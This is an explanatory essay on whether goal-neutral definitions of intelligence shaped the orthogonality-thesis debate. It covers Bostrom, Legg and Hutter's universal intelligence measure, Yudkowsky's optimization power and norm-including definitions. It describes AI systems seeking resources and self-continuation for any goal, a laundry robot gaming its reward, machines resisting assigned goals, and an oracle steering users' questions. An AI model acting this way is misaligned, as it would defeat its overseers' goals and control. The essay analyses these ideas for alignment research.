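# Whether defining intelligence independently of goals shaped the orthogonality debate

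## What is the orthogonality thesis, and why does the definition of intelligence matter to it?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. For example, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still want nothing except paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He described a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents a possible artificial agent. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so an agent's position on one does not limit its position on the other.

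An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips will also want steel and electricity, but only to make paperclips. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals and includes no prediction of disaster. To predict disaster, Bostrom needed a separate claim that certain instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Even a machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi would then have a reason to take resources that people need.

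Stuart Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, to answer people who feel that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws two practical conclusions from the thesis, one of them hopeful: people can build a nice AI, but they can also fail in the attempt and get an AI that does not become nice by itself.

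AI researchers now tend to discuss this in terms of capability and alignment. Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it at a task and it tries. Alignment is how well the system's aims match what the people it serves intend or value. The thesis implies that a system could become very capable without being aligned.

### Caveats

Bostrom did not think that every combination of intelligence and goals was possible. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complex goal, because complex goals take up memory. It may also need some processing power before a goal counts as its own, since the goal has to connect with how the system makes decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

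Armstrong wrote in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be an idiot!") or indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot. Other goals are too complex, since an agent cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. A mathematical example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A Gödel statement is one that a given consistent system of reasoning cannot prove, so this goal moves away with every gain in intelligence. Armstrong therefore defended a restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

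These exceptions barely weaken the thesis, since the dispute was never about machines whose goal is to be unintelligent. A more serious limit is that the thesis is only about which agents could exist. Bostrom pointed out in a note that it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent system the goal of their choice. It also does not imply anything about which goals are likely. Yudkowsky makes the same point about designs. The thesis requires only one possible agent for each goal, and many particular designs may be unable to hold that goal.

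Yudkowsky also separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that at least one possible agent design has the goal. The strong form is a much bigger claim, which someone can reject while accepting the weak one. If aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have no special trouble either, and would need no blind spot or distortion in its thinking to keep wanting them.

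### A chess program that plays to lose

In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A chess program illustrates how we can assess that skill without asking what it is for.

A traditional chess program has two main parts. A search runs through the legal moves, the opponent's replies, the program's answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function gives the position at the end of each line a number, E, which is higher the better the position is for the program. The program is designed on the assumption that the opponent will choose the replies that are worst for the program, so it picks the move whose worst outcome has the highest E.

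If we put a minus sign in front of E and reverse the scores for checkmate, the search works exactly as before and is just as accurate about which moves lead to which positions. But the program now chooses moves that lead to bad positions for its own side, and its search treats the opponent as trying to lose too.

A chess program that negated its evaluation function, E, would probably not be great at losing at first. Programmers tune evaluation functions for winning, so extra pieces raise the score under E and lower it under its negation, yet a player may need many pieces to force an unwilling opponent to give checkmate. The program's search carries over intact, but some of its chess knowledge is specific to one goal.

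Programmers have built similar programs. On the chess site Lichess, a bot called WorstFish uses the strong engine Stockfish 14 to rate every legal move and then plays the worst one. A script in *Worse Chess* (ecrucru, 2018) does something similar with almost any engine, by asking for a ranked list of moves and playing one from well down the list. In one sample game, a weak engine checkmated Stockfish, handicapped in this way, on move twelve. Both differ slightly from the program with the minus sign, because the engine still analyses the position as if both sides wanted to win and only the final choice of move is reversed. That may make them cleaner examples here, since they show that the same analysis can guide a player who wants to win or one who wants to lose.

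Someone might well say that the losing program is not fully intelligent, however deep it searches, because it never examines why it should lose.

One reply is that this complaint is about the program's goal, not its intelligence, because intelligence means only being good at achieving one's goals, and the program is good at that. This definition is goal-neutral, since it measures success at achieving goals regardless of whether they are worth having. Bostrom uses a definition of this kind, as do the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose formal measure scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments.

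The other reply is to accept the complaint. On this view, intelligence includes some sense of what is worth doing, or at least the ability to wonder about it, and a system without this is at most a powerful tool. This is a norm-including definition, which requires an intelligent system to have good judgement, worthwhile goals, moral insight or something similar, as well as skill at finding means to ends.

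The complaint is unclear about what the losing program lacks, though. If it lacks reflection on its goals, so does an ordinary chess program, and the minus sign is irrelevant. The losing program is uniquely at fault only if what it lacks is a good goal, and even then whether losing is a bad goal depends on the setting, since a parent who deliberately loses to a small child is not being stupid. So anyone who prefers a definition of intelligence that includes a norm has to say which norm.

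The chess example illustrates the two definitions, but it also favors the goal-neutral side and isn't evidence about what a general intelligence would want. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong repeats an online commentator's question: how good at chess would a chess computer have to be before it started feeding the hungry? A chess program has no way to represent hunger, whereas people who expect intelligence to improve an agent's goals usually mean a general intelligence that can think about people, reasons and itself. The chess program also keeps its goal in a separate part that a programmer can swap out, and Armstrong notes that neural networks and human beings have no such part.

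### Reason and desire

The debate is older than computers. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reason compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, and without some such desire the total would not move him to do anything. Desire motivates action, and reason only directs it. A desire can therefore be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise it is not contrary to reason, however monstrous it is. In Hume's notorious example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason.

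Hume's argument also contains a definition. At the crucial step, he takes reason to be "nothing but the discovery of this connexion" between causes and effects, and a faculty that only discovers connections does not choose ends. Immanuel Kant rejected that account of reason. He held that pure reason can move the will by itself, even if a feeling of respect for the moral law is involved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* explains. The two disagree partly over the word "reason", but also over whether the bare thought that an act is one's duty can get a person to do it. That is a question about how minds work, and it would remain even if they agreed on what "reason" means.

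According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some scholars think Hume allowed that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Others think he denied even that, so that a person who ignores the obvious way to get what he wants does nothing contrary to reason. Bostrom's "intelligence" fits the first reading better, because it is largely a matter of choosing means well.

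Bostrom cited Hume in support of the orthogonality thesis, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

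### How to tell whether a definition shaped a debate

Two people can disagree about whether the losing chess program is intelligent and still agree about every move it will make. If the whole argument over orthogonality were only about the word in this way, it would hardly matter to anyone who builds or fears AI. But much criticism of the thesis comes from a suspicion that the definition led people to conclusions they would otherwise have had to argue for. Three tests can help check this, and the later sections apply them to the arguments about orthogonality, the testing of AI capabilities, and the claim that researchers can keep alignment work separate from capabilities work.

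At least one step in Bostrom's defense of the orthogonality thesis depends on his definition of intelligence. He discusses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that it may be, but that the man could still plan impeccably and so be highly intelligent, which means the example doesn't refute the thesis. This reply works only because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean planning and similar abilities. He is open about this, and says he avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than that.

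Redefining intelligence can change whether a machine counts as a superintelligence without changing the machine itself. Under a definition that includes norms, the sentence "a superintelligence could want only paperclips" may well become false, because a machine with so pointless a goal would no longer qualify. Yudkowsky makes this point about an agent able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture the energy of a star. He argues that a definition contrived to exclude the agent from being "intelligent" takes away none of its power.

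Swapping words can also show where an argument gets its plausibility. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong observes that it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He counts this against the idea that advanced minds converge on one set of goals. A critic could reply that "superefficient algorithm" leaves out reflection, which was supposed to produce the convergence. The contrast shows that the wording affects people's intuitions, but not which wording misleads them.

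Some questions remain however we define intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that the strong form of the thesis would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because of a defect in its self-reflection that also limited its intelligence. We would have to find out whether minds are like that.

If researchers who all define intelligence as skill at reaching goals still disagree about whether advanced AI would end up with decent goals, something besides the definition must divide them, perhaps their views about morality or about how training forms an AI system's goals. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the definition may have led people to the orthogonality thesis, or people who already believed the thesis may have chosen the definition because it suited them. Knowing who used the definition first, and for what, would help separate these explanations. If researchers adopted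 it before anyone was arguing about what goals machines would have, nobody can have devised it for that argument, though a later author may still have picked it because it was convenient.

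## How do definitions that leave the goal open work?

Legg and Hutter (2007) developed the most precise goal-neutral definition in *Universal Intelligence* because they wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ was unsuitable because it only ranks people relative to other people, and some tasks in IQ tests, such as remembering digits, are trivial for a machine. So they collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, looked for what these had in common and expressed it mathematically.

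### From ten definitions to a formula

They began with ten definitions. David Wechsler, who designed widely used intelligence tests, defined intelligence as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Others mentioned solving new problems or profiting from experience. Robert Sternberg's definition left the goal open most explicitly, describing intelligence as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain". The goal might be good grades for one person and a career in basketball for another.

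Nearly all of these definitions concern an individual dealing with its surroundings, and they measure some kind of success. Success implies a goal, but the definitions leave open which one. Their emphasis on learning also implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter summarize the definitions by saying that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

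Legg and Hutter's summary may have lost part of what Alfred Binet meant by intelligence. Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought that the fundamental faculty was judgement, or "good sense". Legg and Hutter list his definition as similar in outlook to the other nine, and he did go on to mention adapting to circumstances, which fits their summary well. But good sense can also include sense about what to aim for, which the summary leaves out.

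In the formal version, the environment sends the agent a perception, the agent responds with an action, and the two keep alternating. The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of perceptions and actions. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each possible perception in the same way. The definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, which could be a neural network, an enormous lookup table or a person pushing buttons.

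The agent also has to find out what the goal is. A designer could build in a goal, but then each agent would have only one. Explaining the goal in words works for people but not for dogs. Legg and Hutter's solution resembles animal training. The environment sends a reward, a number from 0 to 1, with each observation, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice and change its guess. In a narrow sense the player's goal never changes, since it always wants reward, but the environment determines what earns that reward, just as a dog's trainer decides which trick earns a treat.

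The value V of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. Some agents earn early and others late, so which one is ahead can depend on how many turns are counted. An agent that earns 0.9 a turn from the start is far ahead after 100 turns of one that earns 0.2 a turn while exploring for 80 turns and 1.0 a turn after that, but it is behind after 1,000. Researchers often discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate makes rewards beyond some horizon almost worthless, and some tasks need a longer horizon. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The balance between early and late rewards is then part of each environment, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

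The last step is to combine an agent's results across infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. An agent that applies Occam's razor should therefore do well on average, which requires giving simple environments more weight.

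To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has a very high K, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. For an environment, K is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it. Its weight is 2 to the power of minus K, so every extra bit halves the weight. The whole definition is then:

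Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The sum includes every environment μ whose probabilities are computable and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for everything. Legg and Hutter present it as an ideal that tests can approximate. The formula can still rank some agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one environment among many and not an especially simple one. A basic learner that repeats whatever brought reward before scores higher. AIXI, an ideal and uncomputable agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. Others later used AIXI to argue for the orthogonality thesis.

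### Two buttons

To see what raises an agent's score, suppose that two environments in the sum each have K = 3, and so a weight of 1/8. In both, the agent presses a button ten times, choosing left or right each time. One environment gives a reward of 0.1 for every left press, and the other gives 0.1 for every right press.

A learner presses left once, presses right once, and then sticks with whichever button paid. In either environment nine of its ten presses earn something, so V is 0.9. Its score from the two environments is 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.225. Three other agents do worse:

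| Agent | V where left pays | V where right pays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Tries both, then sticks with the button that did not pay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The agent that always presses left might be a stuck switch or an able planner that knows which environment it is in and wants the left button pressed. Either way, it scores the same, and no better than an agent that presses at random. The last agent in the table learns everything the learner does and gets a ninth of the learner's score.

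The losing chess program searched as well as the ordinary one, but the same reversal lowers an agent's universal intelligence from 0.225 to 0.025. The measure therefore leaves the task open but assumes that the agent wants the reward. Legg and Hutter touch on this when they rank an agent that acts at random lowest, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly".

The assumption is even plainer in a practical version of the measure. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs, used each one as an environment and averaged the rewards that agents earned. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, which ranged from −100 to +100. Because the two settings were equally likely, any agent that ignores the reward scores zero on average, whether it acts at random or plans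 well. Making any agent seek low rewards instead of high ones reverses the sign of its expected score.

This isn't a problem for comparing learning algorithms, which are designed to maximize reward. But it matters for the orthogonality thesis, which is about agents with final goals of their own. Bostrom's paperclip machine would get a high Υ only if it collected reward, either for its own sake or because reward helped it make paperclips. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that observes the state of the world and assigns rewards. They include the goal system in the environment for convenience. With three parts, we could change the goal without changing how the agent learns and plans, which is closer to what the thesis requires.

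People don't always want the reward a test offers. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) gives the example of the marshmallow experiment, in which children could get more marshmallows by waiting. A child who dislikes marshmallows has little reason to wait, so the result reveals little about that child's intelligence. Similarly, an adult may play a puzzle game for enjoyment and give up some points, while an AI system plays only for the score.

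Legg and Hutter considered agents that have no objective, or no desire to act on the world. They allow that such an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is a good reason to leave the agent out of a measure, but it doesn't show that such an agent is impossible. The planner whose objective is to get the left button pressed is different, because someone who knew that objective could observe its skill, for example by locking the button in a box and watching the planner work out how to open the lock.

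The measure's sum includes environments that reward kindness and environments that reward cruelty, and each is weighted only by the length of its program. Moral insight would raise an agent's score only where it earned reward. Legg and Hutter likewise hold that consciousness, emotion and understanding matter only so far as they affect performance.

The weights do favor some tasks, though. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Veness call the reference machine. They point out that a language built around lists gives more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, while one built around logical rules favors environments with that kind of structure. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only under some constraint on the choice of machine. This is a real weakness in a measure meant to be universal. But the bias is toward tasks that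 are short to program, whether or not they are worth doing, so the definition remains goal-neutral.

### Letting the agent set the goal

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky judges an agent by its own preferences. First we list the possible outcomes and rank them as the agent would. Then we count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it got, and divide by the total number of outcomes. If there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and the agent gets its favorite, the result is 1/1,024. We invert this fraction and take the logarithm to base 2 to get the agent's optimization power, which here is 10 bits. An outcome that just makes the top half of the ranking gives 1 bit, and the worst outcome gives 0 bits, since every outcome is at least as good.

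The definition works with any ranking, including the same ranking reversed. In the button example, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten presses, and only one is all lefts. An agent that wants as many left presses as possible, and always presses left, therefore exerts 10 bits in both environments. The learner wants paid presses and gets nine. Eleven sequences do at least that well, so it exerts about 6.5 bits. The agent that prefers unpaid presses also exerts about 6.5 bits, because it is just as good at getting what it wants. This puts the same agents in a quite different order from the one in the table.

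This measure requires us to know what the agent wants. A stuck switch also exerts 10 bits if we say that it wants to press left. When Yudkowsky set out the idea a few weeks earlier in *Optimization* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson commented that we could explain any behavior as the pursuit of some preference, unless we limit which preferences to consider. Yudkowsky replied that attributing a preference has to improve our predictions. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing, and the same is true of the switch. But if we move the left button or put something in the planner's way, we can predict what will happen from "it wants the left button pressed" but not from "it presses left."

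Legg raised another objection in the comments on *Optimization*. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space slopes toward it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be almost impossible to find if the space has little structure or a misleading one. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two ways of producing ten million bits. Making the bits alternate between 0 and 1 hits a far smaller target than making them encode a pleasant song, so by that measure it takes more optimization power, yet a few lines of code can do it. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to a mind that sees the pattern at once, and that a random search would find it harder than the song.

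Other readers pointed out that power can come from luck or circumstance. A village idiot who learns the password to an abandoned bank account can achieve much more than Einstein, but he hasn't become more intelligent. Yudkowsky doesn't equate power with intelligence either. He wrote in reply to a comment on *Optimization* that someone who loses their limbs loses optimization power, but must be very intelligent if they can still bend the world to their wishes. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning that it works in many areas and makes good use of time, computing power and other resources.

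Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. So people who agree that intelligence is about achieving goals, whatever the goals are, can still disagree about what else it involves.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", in a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. The word "computational" excludes muscles and money. The definition doesn't specify whose goals these are, so they could be the system's own or supplied by a user. Because it doesn't include a measure, it can leave open the question that separates the other two definitions.

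### Tasks that a tester chooses

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge and how much experience it has had. He argued that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can increase it with built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. Legg and Hutter's comparison of Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat, illustrates the point. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

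Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, whoever sets the tasks also sets the goal, as in the ARC puzzles he designed to measure it. The system's own final goals play no part. The definition is still goal-neutral because a tester could set any task, but like universal intelligence, it works only if the system tries to do what the tester has in mind.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues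 left out six physical or sensory ones.

The remaining ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Stronger models have appeared since.

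None of the ten abilities involves choosing or having goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the framework excludes autonomous agency and that the definition does not specify whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. People bring some motivation to an intelligence test, whereas a language model gets its task from the tester's prompt. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it did not apply it.

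Legg and Hutter had already criticized the use of human tests on machines. They wrote that a program made of special-purpose tricks for number sequences and verbal analogies could get a respectable IQ score while being next to useless at anything else. Ten broad abilities are much harder to fake than a handful of puzzle types. But human tests rely on abilities that tend to go together in people, and GPT-5's profile, with full marks for some abilities and zero for another, suggests that they need not go together in machines.

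### Capability without agency

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, examines how AI might develop after it reaches human level. It applies universal intelligence, which co-authors Legg and Hutter had published nineteen years earlier. The report uses "AGI" for a system that is about as capable as the median human at most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", or artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

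Genewein and colleagues don't calculate anyone's universal intelligence, and they say that their use of the score "is not literal". They use it to picture a continuum from simple systems up to AIXI, on which AGI and ASI are rough regions, so they see no need to fix an exact border between them. Two systems with similar scores can still be good at very different things. They also consider the complaint that "all computable tasks" is too broad a test, and suggest that one could limit the sum to tasks of present or future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. Either change would bring human interests into the measure through the choice of tasks, without requiring the system to share those interests.

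Their treatment of cooperation has the same limit. In reply to a worry about "solipsistic" superintelligence, they point out that the computable tasks include every computable cooperative task, so an agent with a high enough score would be good at cooperating when cooperation earned reward. Whether it would cooperate without that reward depends on its goals, which they discuss separately. To keep to their subject, they also assume that researchers will solve safety and alignment well enough, though they warn that this is not a light assumption. The measure makes it easy to separate capability from goals, because it ranks systems without regard to what they would do if left to themselves. But this hardly shows that the definition caused the separation, since they give the scope of their report as the reason.

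They also say that, in theory, AGI does not have to be an agent. A system could have high-level cognitive capability without agency, by which they mean planning on its own and pursuing long-term goals. An oracle, for example, could answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing any goals of its own.

An oracle's ability is easy to observe because the people who question it supply the objective, and we could even score it by giving reward for correct answers. It therefore need not conflict with a measure that sums the rewards of goal-seeking agents, or with the remark that intelligence without an objective would be unobservable. But it has no final goal that it would pursue when nobody was asking. If such systems are possible, a goal-neutral definition can count a system with no final goals as highly intelligent, and the orthogonality thesis hardly applies to it.

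Genewein and colleagues doubt that capability and agency would stay clearly separate in practice. Human supervision is slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to make systems more autonomous. And an oracle that answers questions in a persistent world is already a limited agent whose actions are its answers. Even if its only aim is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to steer its users toward questions with more predictable answers.

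### Choosing between the definitions

Chen compares six kinds of definition using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with a precise one, the new concept should be judged by its similarity to the old one, its exactness, its usefulness for science and its simplicity. He thought it made little sense to ask whether the new concept was correct. For example, zoologists did well to narrow "fish", which once covered whales and seals. By that standard, a definition of intelligence can leave out good judgement, even though the everyday word includes it, if the definition is useful enough to justify the difference.

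Chen thinks that definitions based on reward depart too far from our ordinary idea of intelligence. A laundry robot rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes might dirty the clean ones so that it could keep washing. To Chen, this disregard for everything except the reward clearly conflicts with what we ordinarily mean by intelligence. A defender of the goal-neutral definition would say that the robot achieves its goal very well, and that its designers chose the reward badly.

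Chen's own proposal combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Predicting accurately needs no goal, but benefiting needs some standard of what counts as a benefit. For the laundry robot, that could be clean clothes or more washing.

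## Which definitions make good judgement or good goals part of intelligence?

Chen's definition doesn't specify what counts as a benefit. A definition that includes norms has to specify at least part of this. Some people who favor such definitions require an intelligent system to have the right answers, others the right goals, and others the right concern for other beings. Bostrom's paperclip machine is a useful test case because it would easily meet some of these requirements.

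### True answers and good sense

In *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike defined intellect as the ability to give "good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". His standard for a good response was truth, not morality, so a good response to a multiplication problem is the right product.

Still, Thorndike didn't want a sharp border between intelligence and character. He guessed that people who sorted behavior into intellect, character, skill, taste and temperament would agree in about ninety percent of cases, but he thought it probably unwise to spend much time separating intelligence completely from, say, persistence or moral tastes. He also listed moral issues, along with plants, machines and numbers, among the subjects people can think about well or badly. But ability in one subject never correlates perfectly with ability in another.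 He expected a boy's test score to predict his book-learning fairly accurately, his thinking about machines and crops less accurately, and his thinking about people and their passions perhaps less accurately still. On this account, someone could be brilliant with numbers and poor at moral questions.

Binet seems to have meant "good sense" in a narrow way that left out sense about what to aim for, though the phrase could include it. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) designed questions that invited absurd replies, because he thought that absurd errors, unlike ordinary ones, revealed a lack of judgement. He classed one girl as severely impaired even though her memory was much better than the examiners' own. He also set aside the unruly and "vicious" schoolchildren whom some doctors called moral imbeciles, because he did not consider bad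 behavior in itself a sign of low intelligence.

The paperclip machine probably meets these standards. It needs accurate beliefs about steel, electricity and the people who might try to stop it, and absurd errors would leave it with fewer paperclips. If there are moral truths, Thorndike's definition might also require it to answer moral questions correctly. But it could do that and go on making paperclips, just as a student can do well on an ethics exam and still cheat on another exam. Neither definition includes the claim that knowing what is right motivates one to do it.

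### Choosing and questioning goals

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) use the name "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has, and they count Legg and Hutter among its supporters. They argue that we could instead treat the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. A machine with this ability could form its own view of the goals people assigned to it, and might resist them. They see the choice between the two conceptions as a question of values, which depends on whether we want machines that are completely subservient or machines that help people decide what to aim for.

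Whether engineers should build machines that question their goals is a good question, but defining intelligence doesn't settle it. Engineers could build such machines and still use "intelligence" only for skill at finding means, or they could adopt a broader definition that includes judgement about goals and keep building obedient machines.

In a footnote, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also equate the instrumentality thesis with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But the instrumentality thesis is about what intelligence is, while the orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist. Someone could reject the instrumentality thesis and still believe that a brilliant planner with a worthless goal is possible, but they wouldn't call that planner intelligent.

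Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to the idea that an intelligent agent starts with a goal. They argue that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that general intelligence begins earlier, when an agent forms or identifies the problems it will solve. They think it would be absurd to try to make the usual definition general enough with a universal goal covering all possible goals, because whatever the agent did to serve some of these goals would harm others. (Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this difficulty, since their agent deals with one environment at a time.) Weinbaum and Veitas conclude that an agent needs a particular perspective before it can act intelligently, and that it may develop one gradually. For example, when two agents meet without knowing each other's goals, the goals of both might take shape as they interact. They call this formative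 process open-ended intelligence.

If engineers wrote the paperclip machine's goal into it before switching it on, the machine did not acquire that goal through the gradual process Weinbaum and Veitas describe. But their account does not rule out an agent becoming obsessed with paperclips through that process. They care more about how an agent acquires its goals than about which goals it ends up with.

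A definition that requires a machine to question its goals has a similar gap. A machine that asked itself whether to keep making paperclips would need a standard for answering, and if that standard was the number of paperclips, it would answer yes. To exclude this machine, a definition has to require it to reach the right answer, or at least to consult the right people.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues lean toward consulting people. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a kind of organized intelligence in which people openly argue about their conflicting interests. One of their examples is a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the local forests, but many groups allowed only one member per household, and meetings clashed with women's housework. Excluding women made the groups less fair and less efficient at preventing deforestation.

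The forestry example supports a link between questioning aims and competence, at least for groups whose members have different interests. It is less clear how the example would apply to a single machine with one fixed goal, because it has no excluded members to hear from.

### Moral insight and care

Socrates, as Plato portrays him, held that nobody does wrong knowingly, because people who choose badly have misjudged what is good. Kant thought that reason can move the will by itself, and that an agent that reasoned properly about what to do would recognize duties to others as well as ways to get what it wanted. The contemporary philosopher David Pearce uses the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that also understands what experiences are like for the beings that have them. He thinks a mind that fully grasped another creature's agony would want it to stop, much as it would want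 its own to stop.

According to these accounts, the paperclip machine lacks some knowledge or some part of reason, however good its engineering. Each account combines a definition of reason or intelligence with a claim about motivation, and that claim would need support even if everyone accepted the definition.

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) use biology to link intelligence to concern for others. They define stress as the gap between a system's current state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the degree of ability to identify and seek that relief. Like Legg and Hutter, they want to compare very different kinds of agents. They compare them by "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goals an agent can pursue. A bacterium can try to manage the sugar concentration around it. A dog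 probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can care about things that will happen after their deaths.

Doctor and colleagues model how care extends to others on a group of cells connected by gap junctions, channels that let signals pass directly from inside one cell to inside the next. If an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell and the spike spreads, the neighboring cells can't tell which cell was injured, and they respond together. Doctor and colleagues say that these cells are no less selfish than before but serve a larger self. They think an agent that includes others' stress in its own goals likewise expands what it can care about, and so becomes more intelligent. Their ideal is the bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings.

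The paperclip machine is a problem for this scale because the size of its goals would rank it above any human. It plans to turn a galaxy into paperclips over a billion years. Every lump of iron that is not yet a paperclip causes it stress, in Doctor and colleagues' sense, and it is very good at relieving that stress. It does not care about the stress of others, but caring about others is only one way for an agent to expand its goals.

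The light cone alone is therefore goal-neutral, and only the bodhisattva ideal adds a norm. Care may well have driven the growth of intelligence in cells and animals, but designers could still give a machine a huge goal directly.

### Intelligence as a thick concept

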